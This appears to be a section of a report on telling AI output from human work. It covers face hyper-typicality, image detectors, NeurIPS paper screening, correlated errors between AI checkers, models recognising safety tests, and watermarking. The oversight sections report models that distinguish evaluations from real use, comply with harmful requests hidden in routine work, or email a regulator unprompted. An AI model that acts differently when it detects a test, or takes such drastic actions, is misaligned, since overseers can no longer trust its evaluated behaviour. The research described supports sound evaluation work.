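Faces allow a more direct test of hyper-typicality than text does, because psychologists were measuring how average faces are long before computers could generate convincing ones. An older family of generators produced faces that were more average than real ones, and most people failed to recognise them as fakes. It is less clear how average the faces from newer generators are. Most software for detecting generated images uses traces in the pixels rather than averageness.

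### Face space

Valentine's 1991 theory of face space treats every face as a point in a space with many dimensions, with the average face at the centre. The theory doesn't specify the dimensions, but one can think of them as features such as the width of the nose. A distinctive face lies far from the centre, where it has few neighbours, so it is easier to remember than a typical one. Faces nearer the centre are easier to confuse with one another, but they look more familiar and tend to be more attractive.

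Faces are most densely packed around the average face, but few lie very close to it. If faces differed on 50 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, most would lie about √50, or 7.1, from the average. If every feature then moved 30% closer to its average, as the truncation trick does to latent codes, no single feature would look odd. But the distance would fall to about 5, and only about one in 1,000 of the original faces would lie that close. In this respect, the average face is like the all-heads sequence in the coin example. Real facial features are correlated, so the actual effect is much smaller.

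### Faces that look more human than real ones

In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) showed 124 White American adults a series of White faces. Half were photographs and half came from StyleGAN2, a GAN released in 2020, and none had obvious visual faults. Participants judged the generated faces to be human 65.9% of the time and the real ones 51.1% of the time, an effect that Miller and colleagues call AI hyperrealism. Overall, participants were right about 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Those who made the most errors on generated faces were also the most confident.

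To find out why, Miller and colleagues had 610 other people each rate the same faces on one of 14 attributes, without telling them that some were generated. As the researchers expected from face-space theory, the generated faces seemed more average, familiar and attractive than the real ones, and less memorable. The researchers then used a statistical model to compare how the generated and real faces differed on each attribute with how the first group had used that attribute in their judgments.

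The generated faces misled people because they seemed better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable, which people took as signs of a real person. Proportions accounted for about 70% of this effect. Attractiveness, symmetry and consistent lighting helped people answer correctly, but their combined effect was about half as large. Averageness also distinguished the generated faces, but people didn't use it.

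A simple classifier that used only the average ratings assigned 188 of the 200 faces to the correct group, so people could evidently see the differences between the two groups but misinterpreted them.

Miller and colleagues found that the effect didn't extend to other racial groups when they reanalysed 315 people's judgements from a 2022 experiment by Nightingale and Farid, which had used the same White faces along with faces of other races.

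| Faces | Generated faces judged human | Real faces judged human |
|---|---|---|
| White | 69.5% | 52.2% |
| Black, East Asian and South Asian | 50.5% | 51.3% |

Miller and colleagues attribute the difference to StyleGAN2's training images, about 69% of which showed White people. A generator trained on more White faces could have learned their regularities better. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how average the generated faces of other races were. The participants' own race seems a less likely explanation. Most participants in the 2022 experiment were White, but their race made no significant difference to their judgements of White faces.

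### People who notice averageness

Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. Dunn, White and colleagues (2026), in *Too good to be true*, tested 36 of them and 89 other people on 200 White faces, half of them generated. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time and the others 50.7%.

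The comparison group was better than typical because its members were highly motivated and had above-average face recognition skills. Super-recognisers scored 15 percentage points higher than a typical sample, which puts typical people at about 42%, close to the result in *AI Hyperrealism*.

Dunn and colleagues also measured averageness with neural networks trained to recognise people's identities. The networks placed the generated faces closer to the centre of face space than the real ones. The closer a face was to the centre, the more likely super-recognisers were to call it generated. The comparison group did not show this pattern. Dolan reports that people in that group relied heavily on apparent age and often judged older-looking faces to be real.

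Pooling the answers of eight super-recognisers improved their accuracy, but pooling those of eight people from the comparison group did not. This is consistent with people in the comparison group relying on the same mistaken cues, because pooling cancels out only the errors that differ between people.

Among these faces, good proportions are statistically a sign that a face was generated, although most people read them as a sign that it is real. People may have learned this cue from earlier generators, which often distorted teeth, ears or glasses, so that a well-proportioned face was reasonable evidence of a real person. Once researchers remove faces with visible faults, the remaining generated faces are more regular than the real ones.

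A press release reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Uncanny Average* refers to "the most advanced face-generation systems", but Stahie (2026), in *AI Faces Look ‘More Human’ Than Human Faces, Researchers Find*, identifies the generator of the faces as StyleGAN2. The images may well be the same ones Miller and colleagues used. ANU Reporter's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* credits its example faces to PNAS, the journal that published Nightingale and Farid's study. The two experiments therefore provide separate evidence about human judges but probably not about generators.

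Results for StyleGAN3, a later version, were similar. The University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces* reports that typical participants recognised 31% of StyleGAN3 faces as AI-generated, and super-recognisers 41%. Five minutes of training significantly improved performance.

### Averageness measured from geometry

*Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness* (Ivory and Nightingale, 2026) measured the shapes of 1,200 faces. A third were photographs, a third came from StyleGAN2 and a third from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. The faces were evenly divided between men and women and among four racial groups.

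Software located 478 landmarks on each face, such as points around the eyes and mouth, then aligned the faces and scaled them to a common size. For each combination of race and gender, Ivory and Nightingale averaged the landmarks of the real faces to make a prototype. A face's distance from its prototype is the square root of the sum of the squared distances between matching landmarks.

| Source | Average distance from prototype | Standard deviation |
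|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.053 | 0.014 |
| StyleGAN2 | 0.046 | 0.013 |
| Firefly | 0.047 | 0.011 |

Faces from both generators were significantly more average than the real faces, and the two generators didn't differ significantly from each other in averageness. The prototypes came from the real faces, which should make those faces look a little more average than they are, so the comparison was slightly biased against this finding.

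The StyleGAN2 faces were closer to the prototype by about half a standard deviation. If the distances follow bell curves, a judge who used only this measure, and used it perfectly, would be right only about 60% of the time. This could be one reason super-recognisers, who seem to notice averageness, do only slightly better than chance.

Ivory and Nightingale then tested whether averageness predicted how people had judged the same faces in an earlier experiment. They divided the faces into 24 groups by source, race and gender, and found no significant relationship between averageness and accuracy in any of them. This is consistent with the super-recogniser study, which also found no relationship for ordinary participants, and with *AI Hyperrealism*, which found none either.

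However, each group had only 50 faces, so the tests could easily have missed a small effect. In all eight StyleGAN2 groups, accuracy was slightly lower for the more average faces, by a mean of about 3 percentage points per standard deviation. More average StyleGAN2 faces may therefore be a little more convincing, even though the effect isn't clear in any single group.

Faces closer to the average received higher trust ratings in 10 of the 24 groups and lower ratings in one. The effect was strongest for StyleGAN2's images of White women, whose trust ratings rose by 0.66 points on a seven-point scale for each standard deviation of averageness.

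Ivory and Nightingale suggest that the truncation trick may push GAN faces into a region that people find trustworthy, whereas diffusion models learn the full range of human variation. Their measurements don't fit this contrast very well, because the Firefly faces were about as average as the StyleGAN2 faces. Guidance can also narrow a diffusion model's output, but Firefly is proprietary and its settings are unknown.

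Human ratings, identity networks and facial geometry therefore all place StyleGAN2's faces closer to the average than real faces are. This is good evidence of hyper-typicality in that generator. The evidence for diffusion models is more limited and comes mainly from geometry.

### Portraits from newer generators

People seem to be better at spotting generated faces when they come from newer, general-purpose image generators. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) gave 172 young adults a brief training session with labelled examples, then showed them 20 photographs and 20 Firefly faces for 2.75 seconds each. Participants were right 65.5% of the time. They judged about 74% of the real faces and 43% of the generated ones to be real, so hyperrealism did not occur.

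Participants also rated how much each face would stand out in a crowd, and rated the Firefly faces slightly higher than the real ones (3.18 versus 3.05 out of 5). This is the opposite of the GAN result. It also differs from the geometric finding, although the Firefly faces in both studies came from the same collection. A face with average proportions can still stand out because of its skin, hair or lighting, which the landmarks don't capture. Participants rated each face after deciding whether it was real, so suspicion could also have affected the ratings.

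Of the eight cues that Ivory and colleagues asked about, only skin smoothness was associated with accuracy. Participants who said they had relied on it more were right more often.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found much higher accuracy in a public online test. They asked 1,664 people to judge 20 portraits each, drawn from 70 photographs, 70 images from ChatGPT-4o and 70 from Google's Imagen 3. Average accuracy was 85.2%. Someone who always answered "AI" might have scored about 67%, because two-thirds of the portraits in the collection were generated. Accuracy fell with age, by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age among people who took the test on phones.

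Phone users who said they had looked at texture scored 4 points higher than those who hadn't, after adjustment for age, sex and other cues. Those who had looked for a painting-like appearance scored 2.4 points higher. Both cues concern the surface of the image rather than the shape of the face, and resemble the "AI look" described earlier.

The studies recruited different people and used different procedures, so their scores don't measure a trend. But they show that a newer generator's images aren't necessarily harder for people to recognise as generated. StyleGAN2 was built to imitate one kind of photograph, whereas ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 can produce almost any kind of image. Neither recent study tested people on GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana or FLUX.2, so the studies' accuracy figures may not hold for those models. The low variety across those models' images, described earlier, doesn't help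 someone judge a single image.

### Detectors and the newest image models

Software detectors trained on older images have done poorly in tests on these newer models. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 126,600 images from 26 generators, including GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro, Nano Banana 2 and a small FLUX.2 model, and the same number of real images, matched by subject and scene. Most of the 15 detectors they tested as released were right about half the time, no better than guessing. One, AIDE, correctly identified 99.3% of the real images but only 0.1% of the generated ones.

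A different threshold wouldn't have helped much, because most of the detectors barely ranked generated images above real ones. Retraining helped far more. Ding and colleagues trained each detector on about 12,700 of the images, then tested it on the rest and on DailyBench, a separate collection of images from seven generators, including GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and FLUX.2. The table shows some of the results, including those for MAFDNet, the team's own detector.

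| Detector | Accuracy as released | Accuracy after retraining | Retrained, accuracy on DailyBench | Retrained, real DailyBench images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 49.7% | 87.1% | 52.3% | 79.3% |
| LTD | 50.0% | 87.1% | 51.9% | 90.1% |
| CNND | 52.8% | 84.8% | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| UnivFD | 52.9% | 78.5% | 52.9% | 85.8% |
| FreqNet | 55.4% | 67.2% | 49.7% | 32.6% |
| MAFDNet | n/a | 88.5% | 69.8% | 25.7% |

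Unfamiliar generators can't be the main reason for the drop on DailyBench. The training images included output from GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and a member of the FLUX.2 family. MAFDNet also did better on two generators missing from its training data, FLUX.1 (74.0%) and Qwen-Image-2512 (81.6%), than on DailyBench as a whole. Several detectors failed mainly by flagging real images. They had probably learned the peculiarities of one collection, as some text detectors do.

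More capable generators weren't always harder to detect either. The detector MAFDNet had an average precision of 99.9% for GPT-Image-1.5 but 83.9% for SANA-1.5, a much smaller open model. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks generated images above real ones, and guessing would score about 50% here.

In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) built a harder test. They based their prompts on descriptions of real images so that the generated images would have similar content. For the hardest part of the test, they kept only images whose content and visual quality were about equally common among real and generated images. They also made processed versions with up to five changes each, such as blur, resizing and repeated compression.

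| Detector | Hard images, as released | Hard images, retrained | Processed, as released | Processed, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFD | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| DRCT | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| RINE | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| SPAI | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

These are AUROC scores, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They cover only open-source generators, so they don't show how the detectors would handle Nano Banana 2, which is also in the collection. The best detector of this kind scored 0.550 on the processed images when used as released, and the best retrained one scored 0.752. RINE had scored 0.97 on GenImage, an older benchmark, which shows that a high score on one test can be a poor predictor of the score on another.

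Gushchin and colleagues also tested general-purpose vision-language models as detectors, without training them for the task. The best scores were 0.73 on the hard images and 0.62 on the processed ones. These were open models, so the results don't show whether frontier models can match specialised detectors on images as they do on text.

More encouragingly, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) report in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* that their detector achieved an average AUROC of 0.974 on 14 generators not used in its training. The detector uses a network that had already learned general visual features from images alone. They trained this network only lightly further, so that it wouldn't memorise the traces of particular generators.

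### Traces in the pixels

Most image detectors look for small irregularities in texture, colour or the relationships between neighbouring pixels. MAFDNet, for example, halves the resolution of an image x, enlarges it again and subtracts the result from the original:

residual = x − enlarge(shrink(x))

Suppose a row of pixels has brightness values of 100, 102, 100 and 102. Shrinking the row averages each pair to 101, and enlarging it again gives 101 four times. Subtracting this result from the original leaves a residual of −1, 1, −1 and 1. A person would not notice this pattern, but a generator that builds large images from smaller ones may leave something like it in every picture. The pattern would be the same whether the picture showed an average face, a distinctive face or a brick wall.

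MAFDNet also uses filters that bring out fine texture, and measures how strongly patterns of different widths and directions appear in the image. Removing any one of its texture, resampling or colour filters reduced accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points.

Blurring the images shows how much MAFDNet depends on such details. A blur with a standard deviation of one pixel reduced its accuracy from about 88% to 60%, and a blur of two pixels reduced it almost to chance. Blurring this slight hardly changes a face's proportions, so a detector that relied on averageness should have been much less affected.

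The REALIS results also suggest that detectors rely largely on cues other than content. Its hardest images were selected so that content and visual quality would offer few clues to whether they were generated, yet several retrained detectors still scored above 0.8. Their scores fell after the images were processed, even though processing leaves most of the content intact. A detector's failure on GPT-Image-2 images is therefore not evidence that they are as varied as photographs.

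Some detectors could be exceptions. UFD, which held up best of the four after processing, classifies CLIP embeddings, which encode what an image shows as well as how it looks. UFD might therefore respond partly to how conventional a picture is, but the benchmarks don't test this.

People and detection software also tend to rely on different parts of an image. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, asked 100 people to mark the parts of 52 generated images that looked artificial and explain why. Participants mentioned impossible anatomy, inconsistent lighting and unreadable writing, but also a lack of imperfections. The researchers compared these marks with maps of the areas that had influenced several detectors. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best score was 0.38 for marks that people explained by texture and detail, and 0.26 for those they explained by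 a lack of imperfections.

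## What oversight can rest on these signals

The requirements for a signal depend on its use. An editor screening manuscripts needs a sign of machine authorship that rarely appears in human writing. When one AI system checks another, the two need to make different mistakes. A safety test needs material that the tested model can't distinguish from ordinary use.

### Screening submissions

In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS screened every submission to its position-paper track, which publishes arguments rather than experiments, for AI-generated text. Authors could use AI for copy-editing and similar changes but had to write the paper substantially themselves. NeurIPS (2026) reports running 969 submissions through Pangram 3.3.2, which splits a paper into passages and flags those that probably contain AI text. A paper's score is the share of its passages that Pangram flags.

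With Pangram's usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 28.2% of submissions scored 100%. A little AI text might be enough to flag a long passage, so the organisers switched to passages of about 100 words. This made the test less sensitive, and three of ten papers written by ChatGPT now scored below 90%. The share of submissions that scored at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

| Score | Other grounds | Outcome | Papers |
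|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo submissions, or another rejected paper | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors had denied using AI or declared nothing | Rejected | 22 |
| 80–90% | None | Evidence requested | 123 |

The track rejected 178 papers without review, 18.4% of the total. More than half of those rejections relied on evidence besides the score, and some of that evidence was weak. For instance, knowing that another paper by the same author was rejected does little to show who wrote this one.

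To check for false positives, the organisers tested 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT existed, and none scored 50% or higher. With a sample that small, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 2%, though most rejections used a much stricter threshold. Nobody has an independent record of who wrote the 178 papers, so the number of mistaken rejections is unknown.

The organisers also wanted to know whether people had thought through and checked each paper's claims, which a detector can't show. NeurIPS concedes that responsible users of AI often can't be told apart from rule-breakers, so it asked for a version history of each of the 123 borderline papers, with drafts from before and after the AI edits.

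Suppose a journal receives 10,000 manuscripts and a new model has rewritten 2,000 of them. The table below applies the error rates that Nakajima and Mizuno measured on Muse-Glimmer, the model on which detectors performed worst in the tests described earlier.

| Screen | Rewritten, caught | Rewritten, missed | Human, flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 (0.02% false positives, 79.8% missed) | 404 | 1,596 | 2 | Over 99% |
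| 23 detectors, each allowed 1% false positives (11.9% in total, 98.6% recall) | 1,972 | 28 | 952 | 67% |
| 23 detectors, allowed 1% between them (1.1% in total, 83.6% recall) | 1,672 | 328 | 88 | 95% |

The estimate of two false accusations by Pangram comes from one error in 5,000 abstracts, and the true number could be as high as nine. Its flags are almost always right, but a manuscript it does not flag still has a 17% chance of being machine-rewritten, only slightly below the 20% chance before the test.

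The 23 separate detectors have the opposite problem, and their flags are less reliable when machine rewriting is rare. If the model had rewritten only 200 of the 10,000 manuscripts, they would catch 197 and wrongly flag 1,166, so about six flags in seven would be wrong. A screen like that is only fit for choosing which papers to examine more closely. ICLR, another AI conference, adopted this approach for 2026, using detectors for triage and not as standalone evidence, according to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*.

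The examination that follows a flag has to be more accurate than the flag itself, and reading alone may not be. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* studied a master's programme that prohibited AI but didn't screen for it. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants in 2025. Five admissions officers who judged a sample of essays achieved an AUROC of only 0.70, and GPTZero classed about a third of the essays they suspected as human. They also gave lower marks to the essays they suspected, even after adjustment for quality and GPTZero's classification. An institution that avoids detectors can therefore still penalise people on suspicion, with a higher error rate than if it had used one.

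### When one model checks another

Developers increasingly use AI systems to mark other systems' answers, because human checking is slow and expensive. The second opinion is useful only if the checker notices mistakes that the first model missed. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The chance that both are wrong is

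p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

When one model checks another, the benefit depends on how correlated their errors are. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time, so the checker repeats one in ten of the first model's mistakes. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.56, both are wrong 6% of the time, and the checker repeats six in ten.

Adding more checkers doesn't solve this. Averaging n checkers reduces random error only as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between the checkers' errors. With ρ at 0.56, three checkers are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above about 1.8.

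Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied whether errors become more alike as models improve. Good models often agree just because both are right, so the researchers used a score that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions should agree on 82% of them. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. (The full version also uses the probability each model gives to each answer.)

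One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the study adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

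*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend. On questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. But random picking is a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more plausible than others.

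Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) challenge both results in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. When they allowed for some questions being harder than others, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed less than expected. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by every model would look like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost independent, but the correlation returned when they added models from other companies.

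When a model and its checker make the same mistake, it goes uncorrected, whether the cause is similar training or a hard question. The remedy does depend on the cause, because a differently trained checker would help if the problem is similar training, but perhaps not if the question is hard.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two answers. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors correlated at 0.56. Five small open models were right 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20. The correlation among the leading models barely changed after controlling for the difficulty of the pairs, as measured by the small models' performance.

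Mistakes in the answer key could explain a good part of that 0.56. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and the judges otherwise err independently on 4% of pairs. Each judge would then appear right 92% of the time, and their errors would appear to correlate at about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping some labels at random barely changed the correlation among the small models, but those models make so many real errors that a few bad labels have little effect.

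Their results also show that greater independence doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. Adding the five small models to six leading ones raised the group's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

Other recent evidence is mixed:

- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 questions.
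- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. It defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, which inflates the figure. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have a correlation of 1.
- *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found more agreement among 2026 models than among 2024 ones, but agreement with human readers rose at a similar rate. The newer models in its sample were also more often large and closed, so release date may not be the cause.

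Models' errors on multiple-choice questions probably became more alike as the models improved, at least up to 2025. How far this holds for the newest models is uncertain.

Similar prose also doesn't imply shared errors. Models from different companies often give similar answers to open-ended prompts, as described earlier, but two models that both compare time to a river might still catch each other's arithmetic mistakes. A diversity score therefore can't show whether a model is a good checker, which has to be tested on questions with trusted answers.

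### Whether models recognise safety tests

Developers look for dangerous behaviour by putting a model in invented situations, such as an office where it could leak a document. If the model recognises the test, its good behaviour there may not carry over to real use.

Leading models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each was. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The study did not measure whether models think about this unprompted.

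Simulated tests are even easier to spot next to real conversations. In an automated audit, one model invents a scenario and plays both the user and the computer system, while the model being tested responds. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed the tested model one audit transcript and one real transcript and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the model would pick the audit half the time.

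| Tested model | Audits judged more realistic | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

For the refined version, a copy of the tested model criticised each move in the audit and picked the most realistic of several candidates. In another run with a different auditor, the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 judged ordinary audits more realistic 66% of the time, so the problem seems to grow with capability.

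Refinement also changed what the audits found. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests more often when they were hidden in routine work. In the original audits, the requests were usually openly harmful and the model refused them. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator.

Clues other than a dramatic plot can also give an audit away. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates clues in the task from clues in the simulated surroundings. Following this distinction, Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits from the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions, but the tested models still usually picked out the real session.

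There is little evidence that models treat unnaturally tidy text as a clue that they are being tested. The closest experiment is in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, by Baek, Li and colleagues (2026). They began programming questions with a paragraph written in the style of either an AI researcher or an ordinary user. The researcher style made models 13 to 27 percentage points more likely to say they were being tested. Some reasoning models gave "textbook comprehensiveness" as a reason, which sounds like tidiness. But the researcher paragraphs also had technical terms and citations, and GPT-5 wrote both kinds of paragraph, so the ordinary ones were probably tidy too.

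Two other papers are relevant but don't answer the question. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) lists "unusually complete, tidy, or evenly balanced" wording as a sign that a prompt is artificial, but this is the researchers' own guideline, not a finding about what models notice. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) found that tidy, exam-like prompts made one open model write at greater length with little gain in accuracy. The model could have responded to the format without recognising a test.

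Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in how much the transcript seemed like a test, mainly through the model's style. Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts looked the most like real use to every judge. This suggests that model-specific habits matter at least as much as tidiness. To test the effect of tidiness directly, researchers could give models the same request in tidy and untidy wording and compare how often the models suspect they are being tested.

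### Watermarks and signed records

A developer can also watermark a model's output. The watermark doesn't depend on accidental differences between the model's writing and people's, so it would still work on a model that wrote exactly as people do.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the best-known text watermark in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model draws each token, software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into two lists, then makes tokens on the favoured list more likely. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. If each list holds half the vocabulary, and g of a text's T tokens are favoured, the test statistic is

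z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

A 200-token text without a watermark should have about 100 favoured tokens. One with 150 has a z-score of 7.1. A threshold of 4 would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 texts without a watermark if tokens behave like independent coin tosses, which tokens in repeated phrases do not. This false positive rate comes from the design of the test, so it doesn't change when a new model comes out.

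Rewriting weakens a watermark. If someone replaces half the tokens in a 200-token passage, the expected number of favoured tokens falls to 125 and the z-score to 3.5, below the detection threshold. Predictable text is also hard to watermark. Suppose the watermark multiplies the odds of favoured tokens by 7.4. A token outside the favoured list that had a 99% probability without the watermark will still be chosen 93% of the time. Post-training that raises the probability of the most likely next token therefore makes a model's text harder to watermark.

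Watermarking's main limitation is that it requires the cooperation of whoever runs the model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, such as Muse-Glimmer, controls how it samples tokens and can leave the watermark out.

A signed provenance record accompanies a file rather than being hidden in its content. The camera or generator computes a short fingerprint of the file, adds a statement of how the file was made, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and if the file is changed later, it no longer matches the fingerprint. C2PA, an industry standard, works this way. A valid record shows who signed the statement, but not that the statement is true. Taking a screenshot is enough to remove the record, so its absence is not evidence of how a file was made.

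Neither kind of mark would have settled the NeurIPS cases. A watermark can't show whether a model invented an argument or only reworded it. The version histories that NeurIPS requested are better evidence of this, although a determined author could fake one.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires makers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. The duty doesn't cover tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied, so copy-editing a manuscript may be exempt.

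The article also requires organisations that use such systems to disclose deepfakes, as well as generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The rule for text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until 2 February 2027 to comply with the marking duty. It proposed no extra time for generators released after August 2026. The deadline for older generators therefore depends on the amended law.

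Since September 2025, China has required visible labels and hidden metadata labels on AI-generated content, including text. California's AI Transparency Act, which lawmakers postponed to August 2026, covers images, video and audio from large providers but not text, so it wouldn't help a journal screen manuscripts.
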